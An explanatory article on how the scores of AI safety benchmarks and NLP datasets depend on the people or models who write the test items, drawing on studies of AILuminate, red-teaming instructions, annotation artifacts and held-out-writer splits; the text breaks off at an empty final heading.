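# How Much Do Safety Evaluation Results Depend on Who Wrote the Test Items?

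## What a safety score depends on

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system produces harmful, illegal or otherwise unwanted output. An evaluator gives the system a set of test items, such as prompts, questions or longer scenarios, and reports how often its responses broke a stated rule. Crowdworkers, hired experts, research teams or other language models write the items. Different writers would have written different items, which might have changed the system's score or its rank against other systems.

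Developers, auditors and regulators tend to read a safety score as a fact about the system. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) notes that developers cite benchmark results in system cards (the documents that accompany a new model), independent auditors use them in deployment recommendations, and frameworks such as the EU AI Act increasingly build them into risk assessment. In a typical finding, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful single-message requests slightly worse than other recent Claude models did on the company's "standard set of safety evaluations". That result depends on the particular requests in the set as well as on the model.

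*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats a safety score as an estimate of the probability that the system misbehaves on a request drawn from some defined range of harmful requests. The test items are the sample from that range. Because no complete list of harmful requests exists to draw from at random, writers supply the ones that occur to them. A margin of error that treats the items as random draws therefore doesn't account for whatever the writers had in common.

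Most of the scores discussed here are violation rates or attack success rates. A violation rate is the share of a system's responses judged unsafe on a fixed prompt set, so every system faces the same items. Attack success rate is the usual score for red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find or measure its faults. It is the share of attempts judged to have produced the unwanted behaviour. A red-teamer can adapt to each system, so two systems may face different items even from the same person. Attack success rates also depend on what counts as one attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a comparison in which one method got a single response per request and the other got the best of 392. A request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

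### From instructions to score

The steps from an organiser's intentions to a published score are unusually well documented for AILuminate, a benchmark from the nonprofit consortium MLCommons. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) gives "How do I make a bomb?" as an example of a prompt. Such an item passes through the following stages.

A safety score depends first on the organiser of the evaluation. MLCommons wrote an assessment standard with 12 hazard categories, one of which covers indiscriminate weapons, including high-yield explosives. The standard allows a response to describe such weapons but not to enable, encourage or endorse making them. MLCommons also specified two kinds of imaginary user, a naive one who asks outright and a knowledgeable one who adds misleading context, such as a claim to be an AI-safety researcher.

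A safety score also depends on who writes the prompts. MLCommons hired three suppliers, which delivered roughly equal numbers of prompts, spread evenly over hazards and users. The prompts had to be novel, though some could be variants of a novel seed prompt, and suppliers had to declare any use of a language model. Within those limits, each supplier chose the wording, the pretext and the details of the request, such as which kind of bomb to ask about.

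The system under test answers each item once, with no follow-up, and a scorer then evaluates the response. In AILuminate, the scorer is a group of language models that jointly label each response as violating or not. The violation rate, which is the percentage of responses labeled as violating, determines a grade from Poor to Excellent. The grade is meant to help non-specialists answer questions like "Should I release this system?" The official test has 12,000 prompts, and the top grade requires a violation rate of no more than 0.1%. That allows at most 12 violating responses, so whether a system gets the top grade could depend on a few items that another writer would not have thought of.

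This process also used raters, people who judge material they did not write. Their role is easy to confuse with the writers', and papers in the field often call both "annotators". MLCommons contracted two companies to label sample responses. Three of their staff labelled each response, and MLCommons used the majority label to tune the scorer. Raters influence whether a response counts as a violation, while writers influence which responses there are to judge. Raters are also much easier to check. An organiser can have three people label the same response and count how often they agree, but a second opinion on an item does not show what a second writer would have asked.

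What test writers produce depends partly on the organiser's instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found instructions ranging from an open invitation to make the AI behave badly to a named risk with its own list of subcategories. They then rewrote five real sets of instructions into 45 versions and gave each to the same attacking model, using the same judge throughout. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions contained worked examples and 14.4% of the time when they did not. The choice of instructions accounted for nearly as much variation in attack success as the choice among five target models. The red-teamers were simulated, and the result on examples rests on only five templates, so neither figure transfers directly to people. Still, two groups of writers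 could produce different scores largely because their instructions differed.

Test items may also be written by a group. *AILuminate*'s main suppliers had built their Hindi prompts with machine translation and a lay understanding of Hindi-speaking Indian culture, so MLCommons commissioned a further set from Tattle, a civic-technology organisation in India. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026) describes how Tattle gathered 23 contributors from fields such as social work, fact checking and psychology for six 90-minute online workshops. They worked in small groups in shared documents, with a target of 2,000 prompts on hate and sex-related crimes. The resulting prompts reflect a broader range of experience than one author has, but they are not 23 independent samples, because the contributors built on one another's prompts.

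### Two routes of influence

Writers can affect a score in two ways. The first occurs only when the same writers, or people with the same habits, also supplied training material. Someone who writes hundreds of items falls into patterns of phrasing, and a model trained on some of those items can learn the patterns and do well on the rest without having learned the task. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) found this in datasets for language understanding. In OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, a single writer produced 24% of the examples. When the researchers tested a model on questions from writers absent from its training data, accuracy was as much as 23 percentage points lower than with a random split of the same size. The datasets had nothing to do with safety, but the same problem could easily arise in safety evaluations. A developer might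 buy harmful prompts from a contractor, train a model to refuse them, and then test it on a second batch from the same contractor.

In the other route, the writers covered only part of the range of possible requests, and the system behaves differently on the rest. This can happen without any contact between the model and the writers. *Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) recruited 524 people through universities in Ghana, Nigeria and two regions of India to red-team image generators. Participants used the same interface and submission instructions as Adversarial Nibbler, an earlier online challenge whose 104 participants came mostly from North America. Of more than 20,000 distinct prompts in the new collection, 83 also appeared in the old one. Exact matches are bound to be rare, so mapping the prompts by meaning is more informative. On that map, the two collections overlapped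 on violence and sexually explicit scenes and diverged elsewhere, though much of the divergent part of the older collection came from one prolific submitter. Some Nigerian participants flagged an image of a cat's eye as harmful because cats are locally associated with witchcraft, a connection that a tester in California would be unlikely to look for.

The two groups differed in more than background, because the university participants also attended workshops that encouraged them to draw on local metaphors and symbols. Rastogi and colleagues compared prompts rather than systems, so they showed that different people write different tests but did not measure how much the scores would change.

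Poor coverage can also make a system look worse than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, ten for each of 16 categories drawn from company usage policies. The models in the original study had complied with between 31% and 52% of them without any attack technique. But the adult-content category included a request for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the policies forbids. Chouldechova and colleagues also judged that, of the ten prompts on political activities, one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered, seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. Much of the apparent failure came from how the prompt writers had understood the categories.

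Two writers who want to ask for the same thing will word it differently. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 370 harmful requests, each in five forms, and used a single judge. The rewordings came mostly from machine translation and from mixing languages within a sentence. Only six of 20 comparisons showed a statistically reliable change, usually towards safer responses, and no rewording was consistently the most dangerous. This is modest evidence that wording alone has an effect. Human writers also vary the pretext, tone and amount of detail, which these rewordings mostly left unchanged.

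### Harder items or a different order

How much the choice of writer matters depends on whether a writer's items are harder for all systems or only for some. Suppose two writers each produce a set of items on the same topic, and two systems, A and B, answer both sets. The violation rates below are invented.

| Case | Items by | System A | System B | Fewer violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order holds | Writer 1 | 10% | 15% | A |
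| Order holds | Writer 2 | 30% | 35% | A |
| Order reverses | Writer 1 | 10% | 20% | A |
| Order reverses | Writer 2 | 30% | 15% | B |

Where both writers' items rank A and B in the same order, writer 2's items raise both systems' rates by 20 percentage points, which is a difference in writer severity. This doesn't affect a comparison of A and B as long as both answered the same items, but it misleads anyone who compares scores across tests. A's 30% on writer 2's items looks twice as bad as B's 15% on writer 1's, although A is the safer system on either set. Severity can also change whether a system meets a fixed limit. If the maximum were 20%, both systems would pass with writer 1 and fail with writer 2.

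In the case where the order reverses, writer 2's items are harder for A than writer 1's and slightly easier for B. This is model-by-writer interaction, and pooling the items does not remove it. With equal numbers of items from each writer, A violates 20% of the time and B 17.5%, so B looks safer. If writer 1 supplied 70% of the items, A would violate 16% of the time and B 18.5%, so A would look safer. The two systems have equal violation rates when writer 1's share is 60%, so an organiser who never considered that share would have determined the ranking by accident.

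Grading against a reference system protects reasonably well against severity, because hard items also raise the reference system's violation rate. It protects much less against interaction. Under AILuminate's rules, with B as the reference, A would earn "Very Good" on writer 1's items, where it has half as many violations as B, and "Fair" on writer 2's, where it has twice as many. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, noting that a given sample of prompts "may be better or worse for different SUTs" (systems under test), but they expected errors by the scorer to be a larger source of uncertainty.

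Evidence from real data is mixed. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested models on four safety benchmarks and attributed about 59% of the random variation in scores to the interaction between model and benchmark, meaning that models did relatively well on some benchmarks and relatively badly on others. But the calculation included only five models. The paper's index of how well the models' standing would carry over to other test conditions was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an uncertainty interval from 0 to 0.88. The benchmarks also differ in topic and scorer, so it is unknown how much of the 59% is due to who wrote the items.

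By contrast, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that three factors (strictness of refusal, truthfulness and contextual harm) explained most of the variance between models. Three shared factors would be unlikely to explain so much if each benchmark's writers had produced their own ranking of the models. About ten well-chosen items were enough to reproduce a model's score on several of the benchmarks. This suggests a good deal of repetition within each prompt set, and it implies that a thousand more items from the same writers would shrink the margin of error but reveal little about what other writers would have asked.

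### The evidence that would settle it

Measuring the writer's effect directly requires testing the same systems on items by many identified writers, with topic and scorer held fixed. The writers must be identified so that results can be sorted by writer, and two or three are too few to represent everyone who might have written the items. If the topic varied, a writer assigned to weapons would seem more or less severe than one assigned to defamation simply because of the subject. The scorer must also stay the same because changing it can shift results at least as much as changing the items, as happened when Khan and Hadfield-Menell recombined the prompt sets and scorers of five benchmarks.

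The writers should also work from the same instructions, and the systems should not have been trained on any of their material. Each writer needs to contribute enough items, because with only 20 each, rates of 10% and 20% differ by just two bad responses. AILuminate's prompts already meet several of these conditions, since three suppliers wrote for the same hazards under the same criteria and one scorer judged the responses. Violation rates broken down by supplier and system would be a useful start, although they would describe the three organisations, not the individual people or models who wrote for them.

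## Patterns that writers leave in inference and question-answering datasets

The best-documented cases of writers' habits distorting a test come from outside safety research, in datasets for natural language inference. In this task, a system reads two short texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and chooses one of three labels. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, "contradiction" if it must be false, and "neutral" if it could be either. If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field," then "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, "The dogs are chasing a stick" is neutral, and "The dogs are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction.

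The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), released in 2015, has about 550,000 such pairs. Crowdworkers were shown a photo caption and asked to write three new sentences, one for each label. A successor, MultiNLI, used the same method with premises from fiction, letters, telephone speech and other sources. In both datasets, crowdworkers knew which label a hypothesis had to fit before they wrote it.

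An SNLI crowdworker who had to contradict a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks wrote that she was not taking money for her sticks. Adding "not" takes much less thought than inventing an incompatible scene. Workers can also write that the people in the photo are asleep, which contradicts almost any caption because photos usually show people doing something. When many workers use the same tricks, words like "nobody" and "sleeping" become far more common in contradictions than under the other labels. A model trained on the dataset can then label "The man is sleeping" a contradiction without using the caption, and it will usually be right because the test items were collected in the same way.

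### Hiding the premise

Three groups tested for such artifacts by hiding the premise. Without it, a system should do no better than one that always guesses the most common label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs of the hypotheses. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural network on ten datasets. Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, used a basic statistical model of word frequencies. The table gives some of their results, with a range where more than one group tested a dataset.

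| Dataset | Origin of the hypotheses | Accuracy without the premise | Always guessing the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowdworkers | 63.3–69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI | Crowdworkers | 52.3–55.5% | 35.2–35.5% |
| SICK | Rules applied to existing sentences | 56.7–56.9% | 56.7–56.9% |
| SPR | Templates | 86.6% | 65.4% |

The contrast between SNLI and SICK suggests that the patterns come from the writers. Both datasets draw on the same collection of photo captions, but SICK's sentences were derived using hand-made rules. The comparison is imperfect because SICK has only 4,500 training pairs, which gives a classifier much less to learn from.

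A classifier can succeed without the premise for reasons other than writers' habits. SPR's templates produce hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient", and general knowledge is enough to judge that experts are sentient and campaigns are not. In another of the ten datasets, Poliak and colleagues traced part of the effect to grammatical errors, which were more common in hypotheses that did not follow from the premise. Their classifier did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets, and its relative gains were largest on the two that crowdworkers had written.

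These results show that the hypotheses contained cues to the label, but not that systems with access to the premise relied on them. Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into "easy" items, which their classifier had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" ones. Three leading models of the time scored 92–93% on SNLI's easy items and 69–73% on its hard ones, though the easy items might also have been simpler in other ways. Tsuchiya tested this more directly by training two neural networks on complete pairs and then blanking out every word of the premise at test time. The networks still scored 54.1% and 48.6%, above the 34.3% baseline, so they had learned to get many labels from the hypothesis even though they were trained with the premise.

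### Finding the telltale words

To find the words responsible, Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

A score of zero means the word carries no information about the label, and a positive score means the two occur together more often than by chance.

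For example, *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* (Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020) reports that in a sample of 8,500 MultiNLI pairs, the word "no" occurred 461 times in hypotheses, 407 of them in contradictions. That is 88%, while contradictions make up about a third of the pairs. Dividing 0.88 by 0.33 gives about 2.65, which has a natural logarithm of 0.97.

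Rare words can easily score high by chance. A word that occurs three times, always in contradictions, would score 1.10, higher than "no". Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to the count of each word with each label, which lowers the rare word's score to about 0.02 but the score for "no" only to 0.69.

The highest-scoring words suggest how the crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses. For entailment, they replaced specifics with general terms, so "animal" and "instrument" scored high. Neutral hypotheses often added an unverifiable detail ("tall", "sad", "favorite") or a reason, which made them longer. Half of all SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 words or punctuation marks were neutral. For contradiction, the list included "nobody", "sleeping" and "cat", the last probably because many of the photos showed dogs. Even the highest-scoring words were not very frequent, so the classifier must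 have relied on many small habits.

### Tests with the passage or question hidden

Researchers have run the same check on reading comprehension tests. An item typically has a passage, a question and sometimes a list of answer options, and a system should need both the passage and the question. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, withheld one or the other on five datasets. On 14 of the 20 tasks in bAbI, a collection of simple reasoning exercises, models given only the passage got more than half of the answers right. In the Children's Book Test, whose stories have 20 sentences, using only the last sentence gave roughly the same accuracy as using the whole story. The problem was less severe in SQuAD and CNN, so it varied a good deal with how each dataset was made.

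Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022), in *Cascading Biases*, traced such weaknesses to individual writers. They had 73 crowdworkers write 1,225 questions about Wikipedia passages, each with four options, and logged the workers' keystrokes and time. They asked the workers for challenging questions that no one could answer from the passage or the question alone. But a model given no passage answered 42% correctly, and one given no question answered 59% correctly. Random guessing would get 25%.

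The study looked for signs of three mental shortcuts known from psychology. A writer who settles for a good-enough result ("satisficing") might spend little time or type little. One who relies on whatever comes to mind first ("availability") might enter the correct answer as the first option, or take it from the first or last sentence of the passage. One who relies on similarity ("representativeness") might repeat phrasing or copy text from the passage. None of these signs proves that a writer took a shortcut, but writers' scores on them correlated moderately with their results on puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong.

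Writers who showed more of these signs tended to produce questions that models could answer from partial information. The link was clearer for answer placement, copying and repetition than for low time and effort, so paying people to work more slowly might not help much. The link was also much stronger across writers' averages than across individual questions. Malaviya and colleagues found no significant correlation between shortcuts and passage length, the number of names in a passage, or how many questions the writer had already written. This fits the idea that the shortcuts are personal habits, although other features of the task could have played a part.

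### Examples that spread from the instructions

Some patterns start with the instructions that organisers give to writers. SNLI's guidelines contained the example about the two dogs, with sample answers that mentioned animals, the outdoors and catching a stick. "Animal" and "outdoors" were later found among the words most typical of entailment, and purpose clauses, such as "to catch a stick", were among the signs of neutral hypotheses.

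Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, looked for this effect in 14 datasets, most of them for question answering. For each dataset, they identified the most common word pattern in the examples shown to crowdworkers, then searched for it in the finished data. On average, the pattern appeared in 73% of the examples and about 61% of the collected items. In Quoref, which tests whether systems can work out who or what a passage refers to, wording such as "What is the name" appeared in 36% of the examples and nearly 60% of the crowdworkers' questions.

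The 61% overstates the influence of the examples, because several of the patterns are ordinary English. People start questions with "What is" or "What are" without being prompted. A small experiment by Parmar and colleagues gives a better idea of the effect. They asked graduate students to write questions for two of the tasks, with and without examples in the instructions. Of the questions about how long events last, 68% used "how long" when writers had seen examples and 38% when they hadn't. For Quoref, the share asking for a name was 32% with examples and 8% without. Writers who had seen examples also used about half as many distinct patterns. Only ten people took part, but the differences are large.

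Examples can reshape most of a dataset's wording while changing models' average scores by only a few points. After training on the full data for seven of the datasets, the smaller models tested averaged 56.4 points on questions that followed the pattern and 52.4 on the rest. For a larger version of the main model, T5, the gap was only 1.4 points, but for another model, BART, it was about 5 points at both sizes. These gaps could also reflect differences in difficulty between the two kinds of question.

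Hiring more test writers therefore adds less variety than it appears to if they all read the same examples. But who writes the items still matters when the instructions stay the same. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave SNLI's instructions to three language models in place of crowdworkers. Without seeing the premise, a classifier correctly labeled 86–96% of the models' hypotheses, compared with 72% of the human-written ones. GPT-4 alone used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times.

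### Changing how people write

Deleting the easy items after collection does not solve the problem. Gururangan and colleagues pointed out that if an organiser removes every contradiction containing "no", the word then occurs mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so it becomes a cue for those labels instead. They suggested changing the writing task or balancing the cues across labels.

Bowman and colleagues tried changing the writing task. They had 19 professional writers produce 8,500 training pairs with MultiNLI's method and the same number with each of four alternatives. They then trained a language model, RoBERTa, on each set before training it further on eight other language tasks. They hoped that better-written data would teach the model skills that transfer to those tasks.

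| Writing task | Accuracy without the premise | Average score on the other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Write freely from one sentence (MultiNLI's method) | 57.9% | 72.2 |
| Write freely from a whole paragraph | 48.3% | 70.3 |
| Edit a copy of the premise | 40.4% | 69.6 |
| Edit a different but similar sentence | 45.1% | 70.3 |
| Write a sentence that fits one premise but not a similar one | 56.9% (two labels only) | 69.2 |

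RoBERTa averaged 67.3 without any inference data, so every version of the writing task helped, but the original method, with its artifacts, helped most. A second model, XLNet, gave the same ranking at the top with smaller gaps. If anything, the design favoured the alternatives, because the writers did those later, after receiving more feedback.

Bowman and colleagues concluded that free writing encourages a creativity that is useful in training data, and that artifacts are a tolerable side effect. This is a serious reply to the view that artifacts make a dataset worthless, but it applies to training data. For test data, the same experiment is encouraging. When writers edited a copy of the premise instead of writing freely, the accuracy of a model that couldn't see the premise fell from 57.9% to 40.4%, not far above the one-third expected from guessing. Editing took the writers no longer than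 free writing. The researchers suggested that their methods might suit evaluation data.

### Whether current models still use the cues

The systems tested in 2018 learned the task from the dataset. Today's large language models usually answer such questions without that training, so the cues might no longer have mattered. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested this on eight language models by deleting all the nouns from the items. The remaining text is often hard for a person to interpret, but it still contains words like "no" and "never". The researchers measured how much of its above-chance accuracy each model kept. With three labels, a model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 60% keeps about 47% of its above-chance accuracy.

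Seven of the models answered without reasoning first, and they kept 36–70% of their above-chance accuracy on MultiNLI. They kept only 14–29% on Adversarial NLI, whose writers left fewer cues because they had to write hypotheses that fooled a strong model. The eighth model, which reasoned before answering, kept a similar share on both datasets.

MultiNLI has been online for years, so the models might have memorised it. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had two other language models write new items based on Wikipedia text from September 2026 or later. These models wrote some items using MultiNLI's instructions and examples, and others using instructions that banned the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. When the researchers removed nouns from the items, all eight models tested kept more of their accuracy on the MultiNLI-style items (50–75%) than on the cue-free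 ones (37–57%). When they kept only nouns and verbs, which removed the negations, all seven models tested this way kept more of their accuracy on the cue-free items.

Current models can therefore still exploit writers' habits when an item lacks the information they need. They don't necessarily depend on those habits, though, because they answered 93–98% of the cue-free items correctly when given the full text. The new items are limited in that most had only one human checker and the cue-free hypotheses were longer than the others.

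Multiple-choice tests have a similar weakness. *MMMU Pro*, a benchmark of questions about images, offers ten options per question, so random guessing should score about 10%. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports 51% accuracy for a model that saw only the answer options. The paper adds that a model does not necessarily use such shortcuts when it can see the question.

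Even an answer based on the options alone may involve real skill. If the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, a model could choose the can because it is the only drink, which is a shallow trick. It could also notice that the other three are hard to recycle, guess that the question is about recycling, and choose the can for that reason. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the options from three benchmarks, and all the models scored well above chance. The researchers then read 180 explanations that three of the models gave for their answers on grade-school science questions. Where a model had tried to guess the missing question, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time when its answer was right and 9% when it was wrong. A model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it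 reached its answer, but these results are a good reason not to treat every success on partial input as a flaw in the test.

Careless writing can also affect how models compare. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used language models to check 12 multiple-choice benchmarks against 19 rules that educators follow when writing exam questions, such as having exactly one right answer and plausible wrong ones. Problems were more common in crowdsourced and machine-generated items than in questions from real exams. Models tended to score lower on items with several errors, and removing the flawed items changed model rankings more than removing items at random did. This is some of the field's most direct evidence that writing quality can alter a ranking, although the automated checks agreed only moderately with human judgments about writing errors.

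### Applying this to safety tests

The writer of an inference item had to produce three kinds of sentence, and the cues distinguished one kind from another. Most safety prompts have no such label to guess. In a typical set of harmful prompts, every item calls for the same safe behaviour, usually a refusal, so a system that ignored the prompts and always refused would get a perfect score. Hiding part of a prompt would not show whether a test had this weakness, and the 2018 accuracies can't be used to estimate how far off violation rates might be.

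In safety tests too, writers working from similar instructions settle on similar wording, and a system may respond to the wording rather than the request. *Intent Laundering* (2026) counted the most frequent words and phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench, two public sets of harmful prompts. Openly alarming language was unusually common, including phrases like "commit identity theft" and requests for "step-by-step instructions". The paper argues that even unskilled criminals rarely write this way. If a system refuses because of such phrases, its violation rate on these prompts will be lower than on the same requests in blander words. The counts show only that the phrases are there, so finding out whether a given system relies on them requires a test with reworded prompts.

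Safety tests resemble inference datasets more closely when they also include harmless prompts, to check that a system doesn't refuse too much. The items then have two labels, harmful and harmless, and an evaluator could calculate PMI scores or train a classifier on individual words, as the 2018 researchers did. High accuracy alone wouldn't show that the writers had left artifacts, because harmful requests concern different subjects from harmless ones, and a word like "explosive" is a legitimate warning sign as well as a possible artifact. A more informative check would pair harmful and harmless prompts that use the same alarming words and differ only in what they ask for.

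Multiple-choice safety tests have the same problem. One example is TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Evaluators can hide the question and measure how often a model still picks the approved answer. If it often does, they need to find out whether the model identified the misconception from the options or relied on how the writers tend to phrase correct answers.

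## Testing models on writers they have not seen

To measure how much a model gains from having trained on the same writers' work, researchers use a held-out-writer split, in which no writer contributes to both the training and test parts of a dataset. They compare the model's score on this split with its score on an ordinary random split. If the model does much worse on new writers, some of its usual score probably came from having trained on the same writers' work. Hiding part of an item can show that writers left cues, but not how large this gain is.

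### Three datasets with known writers

Geva and colleagues tried this on three datasets with records of who wrote each item: MultiNLI, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. They used BERT, a strong language model at the time.

| | MultiNLI | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 402,517 | 5,457 | 11,096 |
| Writers | 380 | 84 | 132 |
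| Share written by the top five | 22% | 53% | 70% |
| Accuracy without the writer's identity | 82.9% | 52.2% | 53.6% |
| Accuracy with the writer's identity | 84.5% | 56.4% | 55.3% |
| Change in accuracy on groups of five unseen writers (points) | −4.6 to +2.5 | −23.3 to −12.4 | −9.5 to +6.5 |

The researchers first gave BERT each item along with a code identifying its writer. Accuracy rose on all three datasets, though the gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance. Who wrote a question has no bearing on which answer is right, so the gains suggest that individual writers had habits in how they wrote right and wrong answers.

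Models don't normally receive such a code, so the researchers checked whether BERT could identify the writer from the text. They trained it to attribute each item to one of the five most prolific writers or to "other". They reported F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of a writer's items the model finds with how often it is right when it names that writer. BERT scored between 0.76 and 0.91 for the top CommonsenseQA writers, 0.8 for OpenBookQA's most prolific writer, and below 0.5 for MultiNLI's writers.

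The researchers made each held-out-writer split by picking five people who had each written few items, using their items as the test set and training BERT on everyone else's. They did this with five such groups per dataset. On OpenBookQA, BERT was much less accurate on all five groups than on random splits of the same size, although the largest drop was measured on only about 44 questions. The CommonsenseQA groups were just as small, and their results varied so much between training runs that they are consistent with either no effect or a considerable one. The MultiNLI groups had about 6,000 items or more, so their results are more reliable, and accuracy rose for some groups and fell for others.

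### Unfamiliar style or harder items

New writers' items may simply be harder. When Geva and colleagues held out the most prolific writers one at a time, they saw signs that some writers' questions were harder than others'. BERT scored 13.5 points lower on one OpenBookQA writer's questions than on the random split, and 8.2 points higher on another's.

To separate style from difficulty, the researchers moved 10%, 20% or 30% of the held-out writer's items into the training set and removed the same number of other items to keep its size constant. They then tested BERT on the writer's remaining items. Accuracy should rise if the writer's style was the obstacle, but change little if the items were inherently difficult. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, it rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points, for all the top writers. Some of that gain may come from shared subject matter, because one person's questions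 can cover related facts.

On MultiNLI, the same step changed little, so the differences in BERT's scores between writers mostly reflect how difficult their examples are. Geva and colleagues attribute the small change to the dataset's size and to the work being divided more evenly among writers. With any one writer's examples removed, BERT still had hundreds of thousands of examples from several hundred others to learn from.

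MultiNLI may still contain artifacts, because a held-out-writer split can't detect a habit that the new writers share with the old ones, such as using "no" in contradictions.

### New writers in Adversarial NLI

For *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) paid crowdworkers to write hypotheses that fooled a model, over three rounds with a stronger model in each. They reserved some workers for the test set and kept everything those workers wrote out of the training data.

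| Model | Rounds of Adversarial NLI in training | Accuracy, whole test set | Accuracy, writers absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 19.8% | 19.9% |
| BERT | 1 | 35.0% | 34.2% |
| BERT | 1 and 2 | 44.6% | 43.2% |
| BERT | All | 49.3% | 44.2% |
| RoBERTa | None | 32.8% | 33.7% |
| RoBERTa | All | 53.7% | 49.7% |
| XLNet | All | 55.1% | 52.0% |

Nie and colleagues call the differences negligible and conclude that their models do not rely too much on writers' styles, but their figures suggest a modest effect. Models that had not trained on any Adversarial NLI items did equally well on the whole test set and on the reserved workers' items, so the reserved workers' items were no harder. Models trained on all three rounds showed a gap of three to five points. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar writers must be somewhat larger than that, because the whole test set includes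 the reserved workers' items.

Still, most of what the models learned carried over to new writers. Training on all three rounds raised RoBERTa's accuracy by about 21 points on the whole test set and 16 on the reserved workers' items. The three fully trained models ranked in the same order on both.

### Hate speech from a handful of users

Researchers usually build hate-speech datasets by collecting social media posts and having raters label them. A few users can dominate a dataset without anyone intending it. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, examined a popular collection of about 16,000 tweets labeled "racist", "sexist" or "neither". Two users had written 65% of the hateful tweets. One wrote 96% of the racist tweets, and the other wrote 44% of the sexist ones. *Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity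 prediction* (2018) had already reported 1,927 racist tweets from a single account.

A classifier can do well on such data by recognising who wrote the tweets. Arango and colleagues calculated that a classifier that identified only those two users, and labelled everyone else's tweets harmless, would get an F1 score of 87 out of 100.

They then re-examined two leading systems, one by Badjatiya and colleagues and one by Agrawal and Awekar. Both had errors that let information from the test set leak into training. Badjatiya's system learned its word representations from all the tweets, including those in the test set. Agrawal and Awekar copied the hateful tweets several times before splitting the data, so identical copies ended up in both the training and test sets. The table shows the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each label.

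| Evaluation | Badjatiya and colleagues | Agrawal and Awekar |
|---|---|---|
| Original method, three labels | 93.1 | 94.5 |
| Leaks corrected, three labels | 73.1 | 79.6 |
| No user in both parts, two labels | 43.9 | 34.9 |
| Posts per user capped, more users added, no user in both parts, two labels | 78.4 | 75.8 |

With unfamiliar users, the systems found only 15% and 4% of the hateful tweets. Unfamiliarity may not explain the whole drop, because the researchers also merged "racist" and "sexist" into one label for this test, and their results imply that about half the test tweets were hateful, compared with a third of the whole dataset.

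The recovery in the last row also has more than one cause. Arango and colleagues kept at most 250 tweets per user for each label, then added hateful tweets from a second dataset. These steps changed both the training data and the test. Results on a third dataset, from the 2019 SemEval competition, are better evidence that the new mixture helped. The F1 score for hateful tweets rose there from about 21 for both systems to 53 and 62, although the new training set was half the size.

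In *You Are What You Tweet*, Chaudhry and Lease (2020) made a cleaner comparison by testing a corrected version of Badjatiya's system on three datasets. They split the same tweets once at random and once by user.

| Dataset | Random split | Split by user |
|---|---|---|
| Original collection, sexist tweets or neither | 80.3 | 61.1 |
| Second dataset used by Arango and colleagues | 69.9 | 68.8 |
| Arango and colleagues' capped mixture | 82.0 | 75.7 |

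The score on the second dataset hardly changed, probably because no small group dominated its hateful tweets. Its 1,118 surviving examples came from 566 users, or about two each. Ignoring who wrote the tweets can therefore change a score by 19 points or by one, depending on how unevenly the writers contributed. These figures don't match the 2019 ones exactly because, by 2020, users had deleted about a third of the original collection, including nearly all the racist tweets.

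Testing a model on another dataset is harsher than testing it on other users from the same dataset. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021), a review of such studies, describes losses of 2 to 30 points for BERT across four datasets. It also cites drops of around 30 points from Arango and colleagues, but those come from the transfer to SemEval, not from the split by user. A new dataset has different topics and labelling rules as well as different writers.

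### Safety classifiers on unfamiliar prompts

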